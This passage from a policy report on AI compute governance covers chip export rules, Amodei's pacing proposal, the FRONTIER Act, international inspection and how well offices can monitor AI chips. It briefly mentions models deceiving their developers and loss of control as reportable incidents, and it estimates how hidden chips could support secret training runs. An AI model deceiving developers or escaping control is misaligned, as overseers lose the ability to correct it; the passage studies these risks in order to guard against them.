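Orders of up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents did not count towards the cap, and a government could double the cap by signing an agreement with the United States. Companies could also exceed the cap if they met standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff, and reported to BIS. An approved company from a Tier 1 country could put up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country and up to 25% in Tier 2 as a whole. An approved American company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

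The cap would still have allowed frontier-scale training in Tier 2, since a developer with 50,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days. But it would have limited the largest sites. DayOne's campus in Johor could hold about 550,000 H100-equivalents, eleven times Malaysia's basic allowance, if its chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2.

The rule was attractive to a monitoring office because companies had to provide information to get more chips. But friendly governments placed in Tier 2 resented it. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would stifle innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries.

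The administration negotiated with individual countries and companies rather than replace it with another worldwide system. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting conditions. Such conditions can suit a particular project, but they provide no information about countries without a deal.

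Washington also set up an AI Exports Program to promote sales of American AI technology. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the government should use the program as a tool of economic statecraft, not merely to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The remote access rule of November 2026 brought back a numerical limit but based it on who uses the chips. The diffusion rule had based its limits mainly on where the chips were and which company ran them.

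American rules also depend on the countries that make and ship the hardware. Taiwan has proposed criminal penalties for diverting servers, which would let its prosecutors pursue people that American officials cannot easily reach. Prosecutors normally need stronger evidence than licensing officers do, and a conviction years later would not recover servers already in China. The law would be useful mainly as a deterrent, especially to the sales staff and shipping agents who know where a shipment is really going.

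### Amodei's plan

When the US government acted in June, no published standard connected its findings to its actions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed one in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier.

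*Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes how these would fit together. Developers would assess each frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they licensed, would test for dangers such as hacking and loss of control. If a model crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards, the government could block its release or even its training, through a defined process. Amodei now prefers this to a cap on the compute used for capabilities research. A capability threshold doesn't go out of date when training becomes more efficient, but the agency needs tests good enough to show when a model has crossed it.

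The speed limit would prevent a new frontier model from helping to improve its successors for a fixed period, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Outsiders could not tell whether a company was complying, but evaluators inside the company could, particularly if it kept a ledger like Dean and Larsen's, which would record which AI agent started each research job.

Many critics distrust the source of the plan. Responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race. Terry (2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. The November plan partly answers Karpf, because Congress would write the rules and an agency would enforce them. It also leaves companies liable for harm even when they comply,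 and lets states pass stricter laws in most areas. By contrast, the essay OpenAI's leaders published the same day names no role for government, according to Parekh.

Others think that Anthropic is offering too little. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company will voluntarily wait only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this inadequate and supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of self-improvement and very dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 under the proposed law. Amodei replies that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a model from starting on its successor immediately. Fourteen days would be enough to run an existing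 test like Zero Energy, but AISI took five months to build that test.

A slowdown in one country might also help its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's answer that the United States has other ways to hold back China, such as chip controls, and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. This answer is convincing for one wait of 60 to 90 days. If American companies had to wait that long for every generation of models and Chinese companies did not, the waits could soon add up to more than the lead.

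### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create an emergency power over AI models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026, and Obernolte's office announced it as a national, risk-based framework. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) describes how it would work.

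The FRONTIER Act would require every developer above 10²⁶ operations to publish reports on its models and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), these incidents include theft of model parameters, loss of control and some cases of a model deceiving its developer, as well as actual catastrophic harm. The largest developers, about five companies, would also have to hire a licensed outside body to check their safety practices continuously.

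If the Secretary of Commerce found in writing that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they could suspend its development, release or internal use. "Catastrophic" means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer would get a fast hearing, and the government would have to prove its case.

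Fines could reach $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in nearly $14 million a day, so a very large developer might find it cheaper to pay than to comply. The bill therefore also makes wilful violations a crime.

The Canary Institute's main complaint is that the bill provides for reports but not for investigators. The new office could not issue subpoenas or demand documents, and the bill gives it no money. Only the outside bodies at the five or so largest companies would have to refer a danger to the Secretary, who would not have to act on it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* makes a related objection.

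The outside bodies are a partial answer, since they would do much of the checking at the largest companies without public money. But they would depend on those companies for business, so the bill also requires annual reports on their independence. The Canary Institute suggests a closer parallel with aviation, where one service collects confidential reports and a separate safety board with subpoena power investigates crashes. It also wants such a board to be established by statute. The American government dissolved its Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no statutory basis, in the middle of an investigation in January 2025.

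The bill went to two House committees. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress will have Democratic majorities and be more willing to regulate, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any law must survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation.

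That makes stricter bills even less likely to pass for now. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the Ban Superintelligence Act, which would require developers to get a permit for "advanced" AI work. A new department would have complete access to their data centres, and the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. The department would also decide what counts as advanced, which gives one official a great deal of power. But a definition that officials can adjust would last longer than a fixed compute threshold.

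### An international inspection agency

American laws would have little effect on training runs in China. Some people have therefore proposed an international agency, usually modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that an international authority should be able to inspect the most advanced AI projects, require audits and restrict how companies use their systems.

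The strongest military powers have good reasons to refuse. A foreign inspector in a data centre might learn military or commercial secrets, and AI software is much easier to copy than enriched uranium. Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed one way round this in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Under their proposal, an agency would certify that a country regulated civilian AI properly, and the country's own officials would inspect its companies. Members would restrict trade in AI products and components with uncertified countries. Where outside inspectors were necessary, they could start with the physical checks described earlier, which require no access to code.

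This protects secrets better, but it relies on national regulators to be honest about their own companies. Enforcement is also difficult. The IAEA refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a resolution. An AI agency with the same procedure could publish a finding against either country but could not count on the Council to punish that country. Trade restrictions avoid the veto, but few countries could manage without American chips.

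### False alarms and missed dangers

Every one of these schemes leaves officials to decide how sure they must be before they act. A rough rule is to suspend a model when:

probability that the danger is real × damage prevented > cost of the suspension

Suppose that a developer loses $14 million each day its model is suspended, and that a suspension would prevent all the damage if the danger were real.

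| Length of suspension | Cost | Probability needed, $1 billion of damage | Probability needed, $10 billion of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $98 million | 10% | 1% |
| 19 days, as in June 2026 | $266 million | 27% | 3% |
| 45 days | $630 million | 63% | 6% |
| 90 days | $1.26 billion | Not worthwhile | 13% |

The calculation leaves out a lot. Lost revenue overstates the cost to society if customers can switch to a similar model, and understates it if a hospital depends on the suspended one. Deaths are also hard to value in dollars. But the table shows why a short suspension needs less evidence than a long one.

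Dangerous models may also be rare, in which case most alarms will be false. If two models in every hundred were dangerous, and a test caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would flag an average of 1.8 dangerous models and 4.9 harmless ones for every hundred tested. Only 27% of alarms would be right. That is easily enough to justify suspending a model for a week to prevent $1 billion of damage, but not for 45 days. If a second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, a model that failed both would be dangerous 87% of the time, and officials could justify a 45-day suspension.

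Repeated false alarms may also lead developers to expect a sudden ban and share less with government testers, especially while their cooperation is voluntary. Missing a real danger can also damage an office's credibility, in addition to any harm the model does.

Officials can take more risks with measures they can undo. Anthropic restored its models within days of the government's decision, and a developer that pauses a training run can continue from a saved copy. Restoring a cloud contract is harder if the provider has given the chips to somebody else. A government can approve a chip export it previously refused, although the buyer may have found another supplier by then. It can seldom get chips back after they have been delivered.

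Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model, so export controls have to work at other points. This permanence also gives a government more reason to act on weak evidence before an open-weight release than before the launch of a model that stays on the company's servers. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came only days before the model's parameters were due to be released, and neither government had any direct authority over its developer, Moonshot.

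## Whether concentration in a few countries makes oversight easier or more fragile

The American government has much less power over a developer like Moonshot than over one that trains its models in Virginia or on chips rented from Amazon. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States and American companies run many of the rest, so a single government could observe a large share of AI development. For the same reason, one decision in Washington could cut off most of what other governments' monitoring offices can see.

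### Four properties of compute

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and 17 co-authors set out the case for easier oversight in February 2024. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, they compared compute with the other things a developer needs, and with the finished model, on four properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
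| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements. The bottom row helps explain why they want governments to monitor the development of models as well as their use. A finished model runs on relatively few chips and a thief can keep copying it, so officials could never be sure of finding every copy.

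Compute is detectable because advanced training takes so many chips and so much electricity. The paper's example is an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s. A standard server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kW, so the cluster needs about 25 MW before cooling. The largest sites are now much easier to detect, as Colossus 2 has nearly 40 times that power. But most of the world's compute is not in sites like Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's analysis *Largest AI Data Center*, its survey of data centres covered only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026, and under half in December. Sastry and colleagues also noted that an operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial building, and that finding one doesn't reveal which models it runs.

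Whoever has a chip can disconnect everyone else from it, which makes compute excludable in a way that a published algorithm, once copied, is not. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, OpenAI and Anthropic rented most of their compute in 2026, so a government with authority over a few suppliers could cut off either company. However, the government may not be able to command whoever has the chips. A company with smuggled chips in its own building can keep inspectors out.

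Officials can measure compute by counting chips and looking up the speed, memory and connections of each type, but they have no comparable way to measure a research team's talent. The result still depends on which measure they choose. Epoch AI forecasts that if Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its chip output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's by arithmetic speed, but 3.2% by the rate at which the chips can read their memory. The software used to run a finished model can also change the speed of the same hardware more than tenfold. Counting chips is therefore a good way to inventory hardware, but it gives only a rough estimate of what the owner can do with it.

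The fourth property is the small number of suppliers. In 2020, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. It relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia designed more than 90% of the GPUs sold to data centres. Design has become less concentrated since then, because Google and Amazon now design large numbers of chips for themselves. Production hasn't changed much, with Huawei as the main exception, so an office counting chips as they leave the factory still has few places to check.

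These properties also let an office monitor AI chips closely while ignoring nearly all other computing, including people's phones and laptops. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. They caution that the separation between AI chips and consumer hardware might not last if developers learn to train large models on many linked gaming processors.

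### A million unobserved chips

Suppose that an office had persuaded nearly every large owner to report, and could account for 95% of the world's AI compute. That would be about twice the coverage of Epoch AI's survey. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, the other 5% would still be a million. A developer that gathered all of them, connected them well and ran them at 40% of their top speed could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month:

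10²⁷ ÷ (1,000,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

This is ten times California's threshold and roughly twice the compute used for the largest models of late 2025.

Chips equivalent to a million H100s would be hard to gather in one place unnoticed. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the combined power demand of all 15 million at more than 10 GW, so a million would need at least 670 MW. The site would be nearly as large as Stargate Abilene, and satellite analysts could hardly miss it.

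The developer could instead leave the chips at a hundred sites with 10,000 each. Every site would be small enough to escape notice, but the sites would have to keep exchanging corrections to the model. One full set of corrections for a trillion-parameter model is about 2 terabytes, which would take 160 seconds to send over a line that carries 100 gigabits per second, and training would normally require thousands of such exchanges. Even within a data centre, each chip in Nvidia's current 72-chip racks can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others in its rack but only 100 to chips outside it. Training methods that exchange corrections less often would reduce the delays but make the model somewhat worse.

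The chips would also differ in make and age, and most would belong to people who already had a use for them. Some would be broken or still in their boxes, and the office would have counted others by mistake. Getting unfamiliar hardware to work together also takes skill. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, and they still could not complete a training run. A secret project would need many capable engineers, and any of them might reveal it.

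So the million unobserved chips are probably much less dangerous than the calculation suggests. But officials can't conclude this from the figure of 95%, which contains no information about who has the missing chips or how they are connected. Different arrangements give very different results:

| Coverage | Unobserved chips | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | A million, all used by one developer | 29 days |
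| 95% | The same, but slow connections reduce them to 10% of top speed | 116 days |
| 95% | A million, split equally between 100 owners who don't cooperate | 8 years for each owner |
| 99.5% | 100,000, all used by one developer | 290 days |

A monitoring office that tracks 99.5% of chips could be worse off than one that tracks 95%, if a single developer had all the chips the first office missed. That developer could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP every month.

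The chips missing from the records are unlikely to be a random sample, because the owners with the most to hide try hardest to keep theirs out. For example, Epoch AI's central estimate is that chips smuggled to China made up 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. A monitoring office that had observed everything else would have covered 97% of the world's compute but missed about a third of the compute in China.

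No one knows the world total precisely enough to calculate 95% of it, either. Epoch AI estimates about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 20.2 million three months later. The later figure may leave out chips that owners had not yet switched on. The gap of about 1.8 million is almost twice the number of chips that the office would be looking for.

If coverage stays the same, the number of unobserved chips also grows with the world's stock, which Epoch AI estimates tripled in 2025. If the stock tripled again in a year, the unobserved 5% would grow to three million chips, and better training methods would let a developer do more with each one. A more useful target for the office would be to limit how many unobserved chips any one developer could connect, with a separate limit for each country.

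### Depending on one or two governments

A high figure for coverage also depends on the governments hosting the chips continuing to share what they know. If one government hosted all the world's compute and had an 80% chance of sharing its records in a given year, the office would have an 80% chance of seeing everything that year and a 20% chance of seeing nothing.

If ten governments each host a tenth of the compute and decide independently with the same 80% chance, average coverage is still 80%. The chance of seeing less than half is below 1%. But the chance of seeing everything is much smaller:

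0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

Concentration is therefore better for an office that needs to rule out a secret frontier training run anywhere, provided the host government cooperates, while dispersion is better for one that mainly wants to avoid losing all its information. Even under dispersion, losing track of a tenth of 20 million H100-equivalents, or two million, could be serious. Governments also would not decide independently whether to share information, and several might stop because the United States had.

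American policy on chips has changed often enough to make this a practical concern. The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule four months after its predecessor issued it. On 8 December 2025 it announced that it would approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, describes as the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export there. China's government has reversed course too. IFP reports that in 2025 Chinese regulators banned purchases of two weaker Nvidia chips designed to comply with American limits, ostensibly to promote Chinese chips.

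Looser export controls can give a government more information, because a company that buys an H200 under licence leaves a record of the buyer and the intended use, while a smuggler leaves as little as possible. But a monitoring office that relies on these records depends on a trade policy that officials change for other reasons. Foreign customers were similarly dependent on American policy in June 2026, when one directive cut off their access to Anthropic's best models.

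### Pressure on the American testing centre

A government can also keep its monitoring office open but control what the office tells the public. The independence of CAISI, the American testing centre, came into question in autumn 2026, after it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Commerce Secretary had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier. On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cited two former officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

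The centre was in a weak position to resist. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been acting director since. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

The centre has also stopped publishing assessments. Those of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, and by August members of Congress were asking why there were no more. Critics worry the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

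Concentration could make oversight both easier and more fragile. Nobody has produced evidence that the White House changed a particular finding, and the accounts of the new arrangement come from unnamed officials. But when an office publishes nothing for a month, outsiders can't tell whether there was no bad news or somebody withheld it. Other countries' offices also lose results they had been getting for free.

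Sastry and colleagues warned that powerful companies might try to use a regulator for their own ends. They recommended safeguards such as internal inspectors general, review by courts and public reports on what the regulator does. They wanted these written into statute where possible, so that an administration would find them harder to remove.

A second testing office in another country provides some backup. Britain's AISI published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra in December, while the American centre published nothing about it. But AISI had access to the model only because OpenAI agreed, and American officials could press OpenAI to refuse next time.

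### Huawei and a separate supply chain

US chip restrictions give other countries a reason to build a supply chain without American companies. Sastry and colleagues warned that such a supply chain would make it harder to govern AI through compute, although they expected building one to be very difficult. China's exposure to semiconductor supply shocks, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times that of the United States, gives it a further reason to try.

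Huawei is the best measure of China's progress. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's newest chips have only about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, so the gap in computing power is much wider:

| Year and assumption | Huawei's output, in H100-equivalents | Comparison with Nvidia |
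|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | Less than 4% of Nvidia's output that year |
| 2028, only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled memory added | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, very rapid growth in Chinese memory production | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's output in 2028 |

The main obstacle now is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips will use a Chinese-made version. Another 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese factories can probably supply, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

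Chinese factories are increasing their production, but then the weaker processors become the bigger problem. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and would get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. For 2028, Epoch AI puts the two ratios at 11 and 9. Multiplying them gives Nvidia's total advantage:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

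2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Huawei is trying to make up for weak processors by connecting more of them. It plans to ship systems of 8,192 chips this year, each equivalent to about 4,100 H100s. Epoch AI notes that distant chips in such a system may have to communicate through shared, congested links, and that Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well the system works.

The forecasts suggest that a separate Chinese supply chain won't compete with the American one this decade. Relative output matters to companies deciding which chips to buy, but a monitoring office also has to consider the absolute amount. Huawei could add a million H100-equivalents every year, which is about 1% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028 but equals the total number of unobserved chips in the coverage example.

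The office would also know less about these chips than about Nvidia's. Their buyers would not be listed on American export licences, the chips would not have been packaged in Taiwan, and Huawei publishes no accounts from which analysts could work out its sales. Estimates of its output in 2025 already differed fourfold. Export controls help keep China's compute small, but they also encourage China to obtain it in ways that are harder for outsiders to count.

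### Data centres as targets

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that the strikes, a response to an American military operation, cut power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that Iran had attacked the Bahrain site for supporting American military and intelligence work.

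An attacker can use the same evidence as a monitoring office. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* points out that an adversary can locate, measure and degrade a country's AI capability because data centers are fixed sites with large power and water needs. Disabling the transformers or the cooling system can be enough to shut down a large cluster. A complete international register of AI chips would also give attackers a list of targets, so some governments would probably refuse to contribute or leave out their military sites.

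Owners can protect data centres with reinforced buildings, underground halls, drone jamming and air defences. Brookings considers these expensive and possibly unreliable against long attacks by cheap drones. Some of these defences would also make monitoring harder. If an owner buried or covered the cooling equipment, for example, satellite analysts would lose their best evidence.

The risk is lower for most of the world's compute than for the sites in the Gulf. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, notes that most American and Chinese data centres are inside their own countries, which gives them some protection. Hackers and saboteurs can still reach them. If an attack shut down a large site, its customers would move their work elsewhere, perhaps to another country, and the office's records of who was using which chips could be out of date within hours.

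Concentrating chips abroad also gives the host government influence over their owners. Brookings warns that if American companies came to depend on data centres in another country, its government could use the centres as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and moving them would be costly. A monitoring office has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the host can stop admitting inspectors.

### Three possible futures

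Whether these advantages outweigh the weaknesses depends on where companies build next. The table compares what governments could observe under three kinds of monitoring arrangement in three possible futures.

| Future | National office | Allied group | Joint US-Chinese arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| American dominance continues | In the United States, most of the world's compute, given a reporting law; elsewhere, local sites and released models | Mostly what Washington agrees to share | About four-fifths of the world's compute, nearly all of it American |
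| The United States and China run separate systems | Its own country's system; the other through satellite images, leaks and intelligence | The American-supplied system, but little of China's | Both systems, if each country admits inspectors |
| Capacity spreads to the Gulf, India and Europe | Local sites, with only part of the foreign operators' records | Most compute outside China, if members pool their records | A smaller share, with the new hubs missing unless they join |

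The first future is closest to the present, and construction economics partly support it. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the value of a 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries, not including China, and found that speed mattered more than electricity prices or taxes. In the United States, a year's delay cost about $550 million over the life of the site, while doubling the electricity price cost $441 million. Typical projects took 24 months in the United States and 42 months in Germany.

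American dominance would let the American office see far more than any other, but only if Congress made companies report. No federal law currently requires developers to report training runs in progress. Allied offices could learn something from developers' notifications to the European Commission. They could also ask for more information in return for their part in the supply chain, since the United States depends on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that middle powers can keep some freedom of choice by working together.

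The United States and China would have difficulty setting fair terms for inspecting each other's chips, because the United States has about seven times as much compute. If both opened the same percentage of their chips to inspection, Chinese inspectors would see about seven times as many chips as American inspectors, and the United States could reasonably call that unfair. If both opened the same number, inspectors would see a far larger share of China's chips, and China could reasonably object. Negotiators might do better to agree on a type of site to inspect, such as every data centre large enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month.

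In the second future, China makes nearly all of its own chips and stops renting American ones abroad. Each national office could monitor its own side well, but the American office would lose the customs records, licence applications and rental contracts that now provide some of its evidence on Chinese developers. Software that locates Nvidia chips would not help locate Huawei's. An allied group could share the cost of satellite images and compare intelligence, and countries that hosted both kinds of hardware could tell the others what they saw. Only a joint arrangement could check both systems from the inside, and the two countries have so far agreed only on a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents. Physical inspection would work best in this future, because inspectors can count racks regardless of who made the chips.

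Epoch AI's forecast suggests that the two systems would remain very unequal until at least 2030. That could make China reluctant to reveal how little compute it had, or more interested in an agreement that also limited the United States.

The third future would need some countries to build much faster or the United States to slow down. Several American states are considering moratoriums on new data centres. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the United States ranks second to the United Arab Emirates, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. India would rise from fifth to second if it built a year faster, and a long war would move the Emirates from first to sixth. The EU is further behind, with less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute. More than a year after it announced its AI Gigafactories, nobody had started construction.

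Spreading the buildings would not spread control to the same extent. Suppose that the American share on home soil fell to 50%, China kept 10% and other countries had 40%. If American companies still operated 56% of the AI compute in those other countries, the share that the United States could claim by territory or operator would be:

0.50 + (0.40 × 0.56) ≈ 72%

That is the same as the share now in the United States alone. But the American office would have to rely more on information from company head offices and less on inspections, and host governments could object. Security would also become harder to monitor. Feldman (2026) warns in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that a Chinese company wouldn't need to hack Silicon Valley if it could rent the server next door.

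An allied group would be most useful in this third future, because each member could inspect its own sites and no single member's withdrawal would remove most of the evidence. Members would need common definitions of a large training run and of an incident to combine their reports. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend common standards for transparency and incident reporting among democracies. Their coalition might not include the Gulf states, where some of the largest new sites may be.

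Governments in the new hubs that can speed up permits or grid connections could also ask operators for regular reports on chips and customers in return. In the model, a three-month delay costs a 100 MW American data centre about $178 million. The reports would cost the operator far less than that, unless preparing them delayed construction.
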